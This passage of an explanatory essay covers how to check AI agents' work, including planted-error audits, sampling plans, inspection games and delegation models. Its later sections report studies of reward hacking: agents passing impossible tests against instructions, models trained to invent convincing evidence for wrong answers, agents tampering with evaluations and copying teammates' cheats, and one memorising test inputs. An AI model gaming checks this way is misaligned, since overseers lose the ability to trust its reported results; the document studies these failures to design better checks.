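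3. Have a second person confirm that each altered row is wrong and that nothing else, such as odd formatting, gives it away.
4. Mix the altered rows with ordinary ones and have the reviewer work at the usual pace. Tell reviewers that the company plants errors, but not where or how many.
5. Count an error as caught only if the reviewer identifies the planted fault.
6. Restore the correct rows before anyone uses the spreadsheet.

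Step 5 matters because a reviewer can reject a faulty row for an unrelated reason. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research* (2026) tested AI reviewers with 65 planted defects in scientific code and had a model read the reason for each rejection. The main reviewer rejected 46 defects and had identified the planted fault in 44 of them. The test also included 69 changes with no planted defect, to measure false rejections. Most objections to those changes were about real weaknesses, so an objection to a supposedly clean item isn't necessarily a false alarm.

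Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a system's failure rate to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting the system. Telling reviewers that some errors are planted should reduce this problem, since they won't blame the agent for all of them. The company should still plant only a few, because if errors become much more common, reviewers will probably look harder than usual and the measured detection rate will be too high.

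Suppose a reviewer finds 14 of 20 planted errors. The estimated detection rate is 70%, but 20 errors are too few to fix it precisely. If *p* is the share found, *n* is the number planted and *z* is 1.96, a standard approximation called the Wilson interval gives the 95% range as

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²]) / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

Here the range for the reviewer's catch rate is 48% to 85%, so the reviewer might miss anywhere from about half of such errors to one in seven. Finding 140 of 200 errors would narrow the range to 63%–76%. The company will also need the catch rate when it decides how much of the work to check.

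The interval accounts only for chance variation in a small sample. It applies to real errors only if they are as easy to find as the planted ones, and a larger test can't correct for a difference. *Looks Fine to Me* would have reported a detection rate of 75% if it had used only the billing defect, and 8% if it had used only the back-to-back classes.

Ma and colleagues also planted defects in a plan and a finished analysis, which their 20 participants reviewed without AI. Fourteen people noticed that the analysis left out everyone who didn't use the product it was about, so it had no comparison group. Only five objected to an arbitrary correlation threshold that the analysis treated as a conclusion. Presentation can matter as well: 12 people caught the missing comparison group in the plan, but only five caught it in the finished analysis. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) planted errors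 in scientific papers and found that AI reviewers, too, were generally more likely to catch an error the more blatant it was.

Suppose 10 of the 20 planted errors in the contracts were easy and 10 were subtle, and the reviewer found all the easy ones and four of the subtle ones, for a detection rate of 70%. But if four out of five real errors are subtle, the reviewer will catch only 52% of real errors. If the reviewer has found 35 real errors so far, a 70% detection rate means about 15 remain, while a 52% rate means about 32 do.

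The company can make this adjustment only if it knows how many of the agent's real errors are subtle. It mostly learns about real errors by finding them, and the ones it finds tend to be easy to spot. A slow, independent reread of a few rows, with every contract and amendment open, would give it a better estimate.

People who plant errors may also leave out whole categories of error. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI systems, which together caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. Human reviewers may do better or worse on omissions, but the company should plant them in the contract files too, for instance by removing an amendment from the reviewer's copy while leaving a reference to it in a later letter.

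## How much to check

A company that knows its reviewer's detection rate still has to decide how many rows that person should read. Wilkins (2026), in *AI Is Still So Riddled With Errors*, quotes the cognitive engineer Karen Feigh on the difficulty of knowing when to stop checking. Writers usually know when their work is finished, but checkers can't easily tell, because they may be looking for a mistake that isn't there and have no description of it if it is. A sampling plan sets the stopping point before the reading starts.

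### What a clean sample shows

Suppose a reviewer picks 60 of the 4,000 rows at random, rereads the contracts behind them and finds no mistakes. If a share *q* of all the rows is wrong, each sampled row is right with probability 1 − *q*, and all 60 are right with probability (1 − *q*)^60. That probability drops to 5% when *q* is about 4.9%. The reviewer can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is below 4.9%, which means up to 195 rows could still be wrong.

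For a clean sample of *n* rows, the bound *q* is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), a standard formula that *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) applies to AI drafts. Taking logarithms of (1 − *q*)^*n* = 0.05 gives *n* ln(1 − *q*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *q* is small, ln(1 − *q*) is close to −*q*, so *q* is about 3/*n*. A clean sample of 60 rows gives a bound of about 5%, and a bound of 1% takes 300 rows. At ten minutes a contract, the larger sample takes 50 hours to read instead of 10.

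These bounds hold only if the reviewer notices every error in the sample. If the reviewer catches only half, the bound doubles to 9.7%, or 390 rows. If the reviewer catches a fraction *r* of the errors, the shortcut becomes 3/(*rn*). Since the company only has an estimate of *r*, it should use a value near the low end of the range.

The sample also has to come from the rows where the error could occur. The contracts specification allows the agent to miss at most 1% of the contracts that renew, and any it misses are among those it marked as something else. Suppose the agent marks 1,000 contracts "renews" and 3,000 as something else. A 1% miss rate means about 10 renewing contracts among those 3,000. To be 95% confident that there are no more than 10, a reviewer who makes no mistakes would have to read about 715 of the 3,000 and find none, which takes 119 hours. The company may prefer to loosen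 the criterion once it knows how long the check takes.

Reviewers must also fix the sample size in advance. One error in 60 rows raises the upper bound on the error rate to 7.7%. A reviewer who then keeps checking rows until the observed error rate looks acceptable will accept some lists that should fail.

### Accepting or rejecting the whole list

Often the company only needs to decide whether to accept the work, not estimate its error rate. Acceptance sampling, which manufacturers use to judge deliveries of parts, provides a rule for making that decision from a sample. For example, the reviewer checks 50 random rows and accepts the list if at most one is wrong.

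If 1% of all rows are wrong, a sample of 50 has a 60.5% chance (0.99^50) of containing no wrong rows and a 30.6% chance (50 × 0.01 × 0.99^49) of containing exactly one. A list that is allowed one wrong row in the sample therefore passes 91% of the time.

| Share of all rows that are wrong | Chance that the list passes |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 97% |
| 1% | 91% |
| 2% | 74% |
| 3% | 56% |
| 5% | 28% |
| 10% | 3% |

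If the company considers a 1% error rate acceptable and 5% unacceptable, this rule falsely rejects 9% of the good lists and falsely accepts 28% of the bad ones. Requiring a sample with no errors would reduce false acceptances to 8% but raise false rejections to 39%. To reduce both, the company has to check more rows. If it checks 200 and allows up to five errors, it rejects 2% of the good lists and accepts 6% of the bad ones.

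A reviewer who misses errors makes any such rule more lenient. If the reviewer catches half of the errors, a list with 5% errors appears to have 2.5% and passes the 50-row check 64% of the time.

The final error rate also depends on what the company does with rejected lists. If a perfect reviewer reads every rejected list in full and corrects it, very bad lists usually end up clean, because they nearly always fail the sample check. Over many lists, the average error rate after checking never exceeds about 1.7%, however bad the agent's work is. It is highest when the agent gets about 3% of rows wrong, because roughly half of its lists then pass.

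An AI judge can reduce how much people have to read. In the scheme in *Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing* (2026), an AI model scores some items, and people then verify selected ones to decide between two hypotheses about the whole set. The scheme assumes the tester already knows how reliable the AI's scores are. In practice, someone has to estimate this from pilot items that a person has also labelled.

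### Rare errors that cost a lot

Random sampling works well for common errors and badly for rare ones. If an agent makes a particular mistake once in 1,000 jobs, the company has to check about 3,000 jobs to have a 95% chance of seeing it. A sample of 60 would miss it 94% of the time.

A list of 4,000 contracts would contain about four such mistakes. The reviewer would have to read about 2,100 rows for a 95% chance of finding at least one, and nearly all 4,000 to be confident of finding all four. Even an error rate of 0.1% would be a poor result if one of those four contracts cost $2 million a year. A random sample of 60 rows has only a 1.5% chance of including that contract.

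More random checking is therefore an inefficient way to guard against severe errors. It usually takes less work to identify the items where a mistake would be severe and check all of them, as the specification does for the 150 contracts worth over $100,000 a year. This works only if the company can identify those items in advance. For an agent that can change files or send emails, it also helps to make the worst actions impossible, so that nobody has to detect them afterward.

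### Checking more where mistakes cost more

A company can check different groups at different rates and still get a fair estimate of the overall error rate, as long as each checked row counts for the number of rows it represents. If the reviewer reads one row in five from a group, each error found there counts as five.

| Annual value of contract | Rows | Rows checked | Errors found | Estimated errors |
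|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over $100,000 | 150 | 150 | 3 | 3 |
| $10,000 to $100,000 | 850 | 170 | 4 | 20 |
| Under $10,000 | 3,000 | 100 | 1 | 30 |
| Total | 4,000 | 420 | 8 | 53 |

The weighted estimate is 53 errors in 4,000 rows, or 1.3%. Dividing 8 by 420 gives 1.9%, which is too high because the reviewer read a larger share of the groups where errors were more common. If the agent had been most careful with the expensive contracts, the unweighted figure would have been too low.

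Weighting removes the bias, but the estimate is still uncertain because more than half of the estimated errors come from a single row in the cheapest group. One error in 100 rows is consistent with an error rate of up to 4.7%, or 140 errors in that group alone. The method also requires every row to have some chance of selection. If reviewers add rows that look suspicious, they should fix any errors they find there but leave those rows out of the estimate.

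The same sample helps the company decide whether to keep reading. Suppose ten minutes of a reviewer's time costs $10, and a missed renewal costs a year's fees. In the middle group, the reviewer found errors in 4 of 170 rows. Checking another row should prevent an average loss of at least 4/170 × $10,000, or $235, so the company should check all 680 remaining rows. If contracts in the cheapest group average $600 a year, checking another row in that group prevents an average loss of only about $6, which is less than the $10 review cost, so the company can stop.

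Some companies use the AI's stated confidence to choose which answers to review. In *The Checking Problem*, Ahuja (2026) tested this on six kinds of financial document work with four models. The aim was to leave at most 1% of the answers wrong after people had reviewed the least confident ones. People had to review every answer when the tool gave no confidence, but 49% when it cited its sources and stated its confidence. Ahuja set the confidence cutoff on half of the cases and tested it on the other half, where it met the 1% limit in 17 of 20 setups. Having the tool recheck its own answers lowered the share people had to review to 44%, but took 2.3 times as long as the plain tool and met the limit in only 16 of 20 setups.

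The 100% figure is partly a result of the method, which used stated confidence as the only basis for skipping items. A company could also skip low-value items. Stated confidence also isn't always informative. When models summarised real filings, it was barely better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

### When one output has had enough checking

A reviewer also has to decide how long to spend on a single output. In Lijo's model, a defect takes five minutes to find on average, and the chance of not having found it shrinks exponentially as the reviewer looks. Repairing a defect takes 10 minutes, and one that escapes costs 600 minutes later. Below an error rate of 5/(600 − 10), or 0.85%, checking isn't worth the time. Above that rate, the best checking time is

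5 × ln(error rate / 0.85%) minutes.

The reviewer should spend about 12 minutes on each draft if 10% are defective, but only about 50 seconds if a better AI lowers this to 1%. In both cases, 0.85% of the drafts still have a defect when the reviewer stops. A sensible reviewer uses the improvement to save time, so the defect rate of the finished work doesn't fall until the AI is good enough that the reviewer can skip checking altogether.

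Showing that the drafts are good enough takes a lot of checking. By the 3/*n* rule, the company needs to audit about 350 drafts without finding a defect to be 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.85%. The exact results depend on how quickly reviewers find defects, and they change if detection doesn't follow an exponential pattern.

Lijo also ran an experiment in which an AI reviewer, a version of Claude Sonnet, could check nine figures in each brief against company filings. In its instructions, each lookup counted as 3 minutes and an undetected error as 10 hours, so a full check was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of the briefs contained an error. When the researcher told it the true error rate, it made either no lookups or all nine in 96% of its reviews, switching from none to all nine at an error rate between 2% and 5%.

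In another part of the experiment, 30% of the briefs were wrong, but the instructions put the figure at 3%. The reviewer looked up nothing in 29 of 40 briefs and let errors through in 9 of the 40. When given the correct figure, it looked something up in every brief and let no errors through. Telling it to treat the stated figure as unverified barely helped. This shows that a company can weaken an AI reviewer by giving it an outdated error rate, but the experiment tested only one model, with its costs written into the prompt, so it doesn't show how people behave.

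### Audits as a deterrent

So far, the amount of checking has had no effect on how anyone does the work. But people who expect an audit may take more care. Suppose the company pays an outside firm to read the contracts properly, and the firm could save $2,000 by skimming them. The company audits some jobs, an audit detects skimming 70% of the time, and the firm loses $20,000 of future business if caught. Skimming doesn't pay if

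audit probability × detection rate × penalty > gain from cheating.

With these numbers, the company has to audit more than $2,000/(0.7 × $20,000), or 14.3%, of jobs. A better check or a larger penalty would let it audit fewer.

Game theorists call this an inspection game. If the company always audits, the firm never skims, so the company is tempted to stop paying for audits. If it stops, the firm has a reason to skim again. In equilibrium, both sides act unpredictably. The company audits 14.3% of jobs, which makes the firm indifferent between skimming and reading properly. The firm skims just often enough to make the company indifferent about auditing. If an audit costs $500 and catching a skimmed job saves $10,000, the firm skims 7.1% of its jobs, since 0.071 × 0.7 × $10,000 ≈ $500.

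Doubling the penalty would halve the number of audits, but the firm would still skim 7.1% of its jobs, because that figure depends only on the company's costs and benefits. The company can do better by committing in advance to audit enough jobs, say 15%, that the firm would lose by skimming. The company must then keep auditing even though it almost never finds anything, which may be hard to defend when somebody wants to cut costs.

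It isn't obvious what a penalty would be for an AI system. A fine has no direct effect on an agent that owns nothing. There are at least three ways to give the idea some meaning:

- The firm that supplies the agent pays, through a refund, a forfeited deposit or lost business. This gives the firm a reason to improve the agent, but the agent itself may behave exactly as before.
- The developer gives the model a lower reward in training when an audit catches it cheating. If cheating raises the reward by 0.4 and audits catch 7% of cases, the penalty must exceed 0.4/0.07, or 5.7, to make cheating unprofitable on average. Training may then also favour cheating that audits don't catch.
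- The company tells the agent that it audits some of its work. This might change the behaviour of a model that takes the warning into account, but the company would have to test whether it does.

The threat of an audit and a penalty does not prevent honest mistakes, such as overlooking an amendment, because the agent gains nothing by making them. Audits of AI work are therefore mainly useful for measuring errors and finding ones to fix. They achieve more than audits of people in one respect, because a fix to the model or its instructions can apply to every copy at once.

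Human reviewers respond to incentives, and more accurate AI weakens their incentive to read carefully. Suppose a reviewer gets a bonus for each error found, and the effort of reading carefully is worth $10 a row to them. If 1% of the rows are wrong and careful reading finds 70% of the errors, the bonus must be at least $1,429 to make careful reading worthwhile. If only 0.1% are wrong, the bonus must be ten times as large. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites a similar result by Bastani and Cachon, that the pay needed to keep supervisors vigilant rises as AI becomes more accurate. Also paying reviewers for finding planted errors would lower the necessary bonus.

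### A model of delegation and verification

Workers who can use AI have a similar choice to make, between doing a job themselves and delegating it, with or without a check. In March, Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, modelled what a rational worker would do. Let *W* be the worker's chance of doing the job correctly, *A* the AI's chance, *d* the probability that the worker delegates, and *c* the share of the AI's errors that the worker catches. A worker who catches an error redoes the job from scratch. The chance of success is

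(1 − *d*)*W* + *dA* + *d*(1 − *A*)*cW*.

The first term covers jobs the worker does by hand, the second covers jobs the AI gets right, and the third covers AI errors that the worker catches and corrects.

In the default example, the worker succeeds 75% of the time and the AI 65%, so delegating everything without checking lowers the success rate by 10 points. If the worker catches a share *c* of the AI's errors and redoes those jobs, the success rate is 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.75*c*, which reaches 75% when *c* is about 38%. In 100 jobs, the AI gets 35 wrong, and the worker catches and redoes about 13 of them. About 10 of those succeed, which makes up for the AI's lower accuracy. A worker who caught every error would reach 91%. The model leaves out false alarms, and a worker who also replaced some correct work with mistakes would need to catch somewhat more than 38% of errors.

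Whether workers check depends on what they gain from it. In the example, a success is worth 14 units more to the worker than a failure. Delegating without checking lowers the chance of success by 0.10, which reduces the worker's expected payoff by 0.10 × 14, or 1.4 units, but it saves the effort of doing the job, which varies from one worker to another. Suppose two almost identical workers are both too poor at checking to gain from it. One would need 1.35 units of effort to do the job, so does it by hand and succeeds 75% of the time. The other would need 1.45 units, so delegates without checking and succeeds 65% of the time.

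The institution would much prefer the second worker to do the job by hand. A success is worth 26 units more to it than a failure, and it bears only 30% of the burden of the worker's effort. If the worker delegates, the institution loses 2.6 units from the lower chance of success and saves about 0.4 units of effort. The two disagree because they have different amounts at stake, not because the worker is lazy or overestimates the AI.

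A better AI can make the outcome worse. Suppose a worker who is poor at checking does the job by hand, which takes 1 unit of effort and succeeds 75% of the time. The institution then buys a better AI that succeeds 70% of the time. Delegating without checking now takes the worker only 0.7 units, so the worker delegates and the success rate falls to 70%.

Better checking skills can also leave the institution slightly worse off. With the original AI, the same worker starts to delegate once their checking skill passes a certain level. Their checking effort then jumps from zero to three-quarters of the maximum, but they catch only 35% of the AI's errors, and success falls to 74%. With a little more skill, they would catch more than 38%.

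These jumps occur because the worker's payoff rises or falls in a straight line with the amount delegated, so the worker does best by delegating everything or nothing. When Huang and colleagues add a cost that grows faster as delegation increases, some workers delegate only part of their work and the jumps become gradual changes, but the conflict between worker and institution remains.

An institution could pay workers more for success, which would make careless delegation less attractive. A bonus of 1 unit would raise the cost of unchecked delegation to 1.5, so a worker who needs 1.45 units of effort to do the task manually would go back to doing it that way. But the institution would also pay the bonus to workers whose behaviour it doesn't change. Rewarding visible checking expands the range of workers who verify, though the institution would have to measure something harder to fake than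 clicks, such as how many planted errors a worker catches.

Huang and colleagues also show how to fit the model to data from clinicians reading chest X-rays. Working alone, one clinician got all 14 diagnoses right in 17 of 38 cases, and the AI did so in 14 cases. With the AI's help, the clinician got 15 cases right and took about a third less time. In the model's terms, the clinician caught only 9% of the AI's errors. The differences in accuracy are only two or three cases, so this example illustrates how to use the model but doesn't test it.

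### Does AI output outgrow human checking?

The same problem may affect whole economies. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* argues that as AI makes work cheap to produce, human capacity to verify it becomes the main limit on growth. It compares two costs for each task. The cost to automate the task falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost to verify the result is

expert's wage × time until the outcome is known / expert's experience.

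Doubling the computing power halves the cost of doing a task with AI but leaves the cost of having people check it unchanged. The share of tasks that AI can affordably do therefore grows faster than the share that people can affordably check. Long-term business strategy is in the first group but not the second, because an answer costs almost nothing but nobody learns for years whether it was right. Firms may still use such answers unchecked, because they keep the gains while others bear part of the losses.

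The supply of checkers may also shrink. People become experts partly by doing routine work, so automating junior jobs leaves fewer people who can check senior work. Experts also train their replacements when they record what they know. Using AI to check AI gives false confidence if both miss the same errors.

This argument is theoretical, and its formula for verification probably overstates some costs. The formula counts the expert's wage for the whole wait until the outcome is known, on the grounds that the expert remains liable during that time. But an expert who spends an hour reviewing a five-year plan can do other work for the next five years.

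The basic arithmetic of a fixed checking capacity is simple, however. In the model of *Execution and Evaluation* (2026), machines can do a share *m* of the checking at any scale, and people do the rest. The share of output that gets checked is

*m* + (1 − *m*) × (human capacity / human work required).

If machines can do 20% of the checking and people have time for half of the rest, the checked share is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5, or 60%. If output doubles, the checked share falls to 40%. But if machines could do 90% of the checking, the same doubling would only lower that share from 95% to 92.5%.

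More output can also cancel out the benefit of better accuracy. In an example from *Flow-by-Flow*, AI triples the number of applications an agency receives and better screening halves its error rate, so its harmful approvals rise by half.

Fahn and Li reply that organisations shouldn't review AI work the way they reviewed human work. They recommend verifying earlier, by writing better specifications, constraints and tests, because nobody can read AI-written code line by line as fast as it arrives. For work that nobody can specify formally, they recommend that firms reward people for catching subtle errors. In the formula above, the first proposal raises *m* and the second makes human checking more effective.

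Another reply is that AI will learn to verify its own work. *Reliable AI Needs to Externalize Implicit Knowledge* (2026) objects that a model can't detect errors it makes consistently, and that verifying work requires the same capabilities as producing it. The second objection is too broad, because Lean's kernel can check a proof it could never have found, and a cheap critic improved the work of several coding agents. The objection is stronger for work without such a check. The paper also argues that even if AI could verify everything perfectly, important decisions would still need a person who understands the content and accepts responsibility for using it.

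*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) instead argues that specification is the main limit. It divides human effort into checking and the decisions only a person can make, and treats each as a share of the job's size. If the decisions take 10% and checking takes 20%, a 100-hour job needs 30 hours of human effort. Even if checking were perfect and took no time, the decisions would still take 10 hours, because a person can know that an answer is wrong without knowing the right one.

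Achim (2026), in *The Verification Bottleneck*, finds that peer review suffers from poor screening as well as from the amount of output. Editors can't see a paper's quality before review, so they partly rely on its scope, because ambitious work used to be hard for weaker researchers to produce. AI makes such work easier to produce, so editors spend more of their reviewers' time on weak papers. Reviewers then get less scientific value from each hour and volunteer fewer hours. In the model, making research easier to produce eventually stops increasing verified knowledge and may reduce it. The reduction would never happen if editors could observe quality directly, so better preliminary screening can help even if the number of reviewers stays the same.

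### How much time checking takes

Measurements of checking time are scarce, and most were made with models that are now well behind the best. GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks, offers one of the clearest comparisons. According to Lijo, experts needed 404 minutes on average to do a task and 109 to review an AI's attempt, which GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes to produce. If an expert reviews every attempt and none needs repair, a task takes about 113.5 minutes on average, which is 3.6 times as fast as doing it without AI. If the expert also redoes the 61% of attempts that weren't rated better than human work, the work is only 1.12 times as fast.

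OpenAI announced that models could do these tasks roughly 100 times as fast as experts, but that figure counts only the model's time. If experts still spend 109 minutes on each review, even an instant and perfect model couldn't make this process more than 3.7 times as fast. The 109 minutes comes from people grading the benchmark, so an expert reviewing work for their own use might be quicker or slower.

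A METR trial in early 2025 found that AI tools made 16 experienced software developers 19% slower. Lijo reanalysed the data and found a slowdown of 19% if each task counts equally, or 24% if each hour does. Developers spent 14.9 minutes per task fixing problems found by reviewers when they used AI and 9.7 minutes when they didn't, but the difference could be due to chance. By late 2025, developers who returned for a second trial were about 18% faster with AI. Only nine returned, and METR warned that they might not be typical, so the result is tentative, but it still makes the original slowdown a poor guide to current tools.

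In a survey that Achim cites, 46% of scientists who said AI saved them time also said they spent more than a quarter of that time checking its output. They still saved time overall by their own estimates, but such estimates can be wrong. The developers in METR's first trial misjudged their own speedup by about 40 percentage points.

Having AI check the work saves human time but costs money. In tests of coding agents, *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) found that having a model verify every step of its own work cost 3.0 to 3.9 times as much as no verification, while using a small separate model cost 2.1 to 2.3 times as much. The critic tested by Zhang, Zhu and colleagues read only the finished work and added at most 25% to the cost. The timing of a check can therefore affect its cost as much as the choice of checker.

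Lijo had a small Claude model draft 20 financial briefs and a larger one check every line. The larger model made no corrections, and the process cost 2.2 times as much and took 3.2 times as long as having the larger model write the briefs alone. Across the whole study, the small model wrote 140 briefs without an error of its own, which puts its error rate below about 2.1% with 95% confidence. A full check was worthwhile only if the error rate was above 4.5%, so a company with the same costs could have stopped reviewing these briefs.

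## Work shaped to pass the check

A check that catches most ordinary mistakes may catch far fewer once its results affect which work gets produced. In the contracts job, a program confirms that each quotation appears in its file, which catches invented clauses. Suppose the agent can run this program and revise the spreadsheet until every row passes. It could make a failed row pass by finding the real renewal clause or by quoting any other sentence from the file, so a perfect score is now weaker evidence that the rows are right.

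A check can shape work in three ways. Someone can make many attempts and keep one that passes, a developer can train the model on the check's score, or the agent can work out how it will be graded and aim for that. Reward hacking means scoring well on a check by means that don't achieve what the check was meant to measure. Retrying until an attempt passes can have much the same result, even if nobody is trying to fool the check.

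### Retrying until something passes

Suppose a company gives an agent 2,000 jobs, half easy and half hard. The agent produces a good output 80% of the time on easy jobs and 5% of the time on hard ones. The check passes every good output and 10% of bad ones. Whenever an output fails the check, the agent tries again.

| Attempts allowed | Good outputs accepted | Bad outputs accepted | Bad share of accepted |
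|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 850 | 115 | 12% |
| 2 | 1,037 | 200 | 16% |
| 3 | 1,099 | 270 | 20% |
| 10 | 1,248 | 543 | 30% |
| No limit | 1,320 | 680 | 34% |

Nearly all the easy jobs pass within two attempts, so later attempts are almost all on hard jobs. Each attempt on a hard job has a 5% chance of producing a good output and a 9.5% chance of producing a bad one that passes.

For any one kind of job, retrying doesn't change the share of accepted outputs that are bad. That share depends only on how often the agent produces bad work and how often the check errs. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) shows that extra attempts only make it more likely that something passes. For the hard jobs, 66% of accepted outputs are bad whether they come from the first attempt or the fiftieth. The overall bad share rises with retries because more of the accepted outputs come from hard jobs.

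If a bad output costs as much as a good one is worth, the company should stop after two attempts, even if further attempts are free. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) found similarly low limits for older models on short programming tasks. When a bad program cost four times what a good one was worth, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models. When a bad program cost enough, it was better not to use the model at all.

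Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, had human experts re-examine maths answers that an automatic check had passed. Where a model had needed two attempts to get a pass, 28% of the passing answers were wrong. This rose to 35% for three or four attempts and 49% for five to eight. Two AI judges judged only 24% and 13% of the answers in that last group to be wrong, so a second automatic check would have missed many of the wrong answers. An evaluator should therefore ask how many attempts came before the accepted one.

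### Training on the score

Training repeats this selection many times and builds the results into the model. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats an AI judge's score as the sum of an output's true quality, the judge's biases and random noise. A model can raise its score by improving the work or by exploiting a bias, such as a preference for long answers, and training rewards both equally.

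Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether the same thing happens with human approval. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually trains a model on an automatic score that imitates human ratings. The researchers trained one small model to answer two-choice questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. They rewarded the second model when its programs passed the two simplest tests, because a pilot study had shown people mostly check programs with a few simple tests.

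People then judged outputs from before and after training, without knowing which were which. For the questions, 35 experienced readers had three minutes per answer. For the programs, 10 students had ten minutes each and could run their own tests.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval (points) | False acceptance before training | False acceptance after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model built for the task | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
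| Questions, reward model based on general preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training barely changed the models' correctness, but they invented more convincing evidence for wrong answers and wrote programs that were harder to read. Some faulty programs passed all of the three to five tests an evaluator wrote.

Later work has weakened the study's conclusion. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* that major bugs in the training code may explain much of the result. The code cut passages from about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) to under 500, so the model usually couldn't tell which answer was right. The reward model didn't see the passage, so it could judge only how convincing an argument sounded. When Chandna and colleagues fixed these problems in one of the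 three setups and used a newer model, accuracy rose along with the reward, but they didn't repeat the human evaluation. Wen and colleagues replied that they had withheld the passage from the task-specific reward model on purpose, because real evaluators often lack time to read the sources.

The study is therefore better evidence about training against a judge that can't see the source than about RLHF in general. A company would create the same conditions by rewarding contract memos without checking them against the contracts.

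Research from 2026 suggests that the underlying problem persists with AI judges. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites an experiment in which models added long assessments of their own work to fool the judge. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) looks for such effects by having the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family grade the model's responses every 20 training steps. If the training judge's scores rise while the stronger judge's fall, this suggests the model is learning to please the training judge. Constant generosity can't explain that pattern, because it would raise a judge's scores throughout. The stronger judge can also be wrong, and these measurements don't show whether people would be fooled.

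### Agents that consider how they will be graded

While doing the job, an agent can also aim to pass the check rather than meet the specification. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured this in *ImpossibleBench* by changing tests to contradict the task description. They told agents to follow the description, so any pass meant the agent had broken the instructions. GPT-5 passed the tests on 76% of one set of impossible bug fixes, but on only 2.9% of a comparable set of shorter problems.

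*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) reports that reasoning about the evaluation became more common as OpenAI trained its o3 models, but was less common in the newer GPT-5.5 than in late o3. The model often wavers between several guesses about what the evaluator wants, which makes it hard to tell which guess led to the final action. An evaluator who reads this reasoning may learn that the model thought about the grader, but not whether this affected the work.

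Gomez (2026) reports in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* that agents also tampered with evaluations in 2026, outside experiments designed to study cheating.

### How cheating spreads between agents

Agents that work in teams can copy one another's cheating. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 preregistered experiments with about 20,000 agents based on six frontier models. Each agent received a programming problem in which one visible test expected a wrong answer, so correct code would fail. The instructions forbade writing code to get around the tests and told agents that couldn't complete the task to stop and explain why.

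Seven percent of agents cheated when working alone. In teams that shared a record of their submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced the increase to a sentence telling teams that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. When agents working alone received that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated.

Seeing an accepted cheat had a much larger effect. When the record included a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% of agents cheated, compared with 4% when they saw only honest work. The effect appeared in every OpenAI model tested, but Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 runs where it could see an accepted cheat.

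Rejecting a cheat did little to stop later agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat in the record also cheated. In another, adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance lowered copying from 96% to 68%. Vaid suggests that agents copy because an "accepted" label acts as permission and because the code shows how to pass a test that every honest solution fails. A rejection may remove the permission, but agents can still see the method. Deleting rejected cheats from the record might work better, though Vaid didn't test this.

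The behaviour also carried over to a new problem with an empty record. In the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat on the second problem, compared with 32% of those that hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%, so starting a new session removed most of the difference.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each able to see the code of six neighbours, with no labels showing what had been accepted. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Warnings from honest agents held the cheating rate to 12% after three rounds, compared with 30% without them. But on a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rules.

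Warnings worked best before the system had accepted a cheat. In a separate team experiment, 20% of warned agents cheated when the cheat had no label, compared with 82% when the record marked it as accepted.

These rates are good evidence that testing agents one at a time can miss how they behave together. They shouldn't be taken as forecasts for ordinary teams, because every problem had a test that no honest solution could pass, most of the experiments used a single model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and Vaid usually planted the first cheat.

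### Held-out and changing checks

Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, a kind of held-out check that the agent can neither see nor train on. For the contracts, a lawyer could classify 100 files in advance and keep the answers from the agent. The company would then compare the agent's rows for those files with the lawyer's answers.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measures reward hacking by the gap between visible and hidden test scores. In one of its 30 tasks, an agent builds a database. The visible tests try each type of command separately, while the hidden tests combine several in one query, as the specification requires. Across the benchmark, agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but Claude Code's hidden scores were 43 to 48 points lower. Larger programs tended to have larger gaps, and giving agents more chances to improve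 their code didn't reliably close them. In one case, an agent asked for a compiler instead produced a 2,900-line table of memorised test inputs.

A gap can have innocent causes, however. Much of the gap probably comes from agents trying to build a working database and failing to make its parts fit together. *Countdown-Code* (2026) notes that passing visible tests and failing hidden ones is not in itself evidence of reward hacking. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), a test of agents on machine-learning tasks, most runs did at least slightly worse on held-out data. The median gap was much larger in runs that an AI judge had labelled as reward hacking, but the judge had seen the held-out scores, so the comparison is partly circular.

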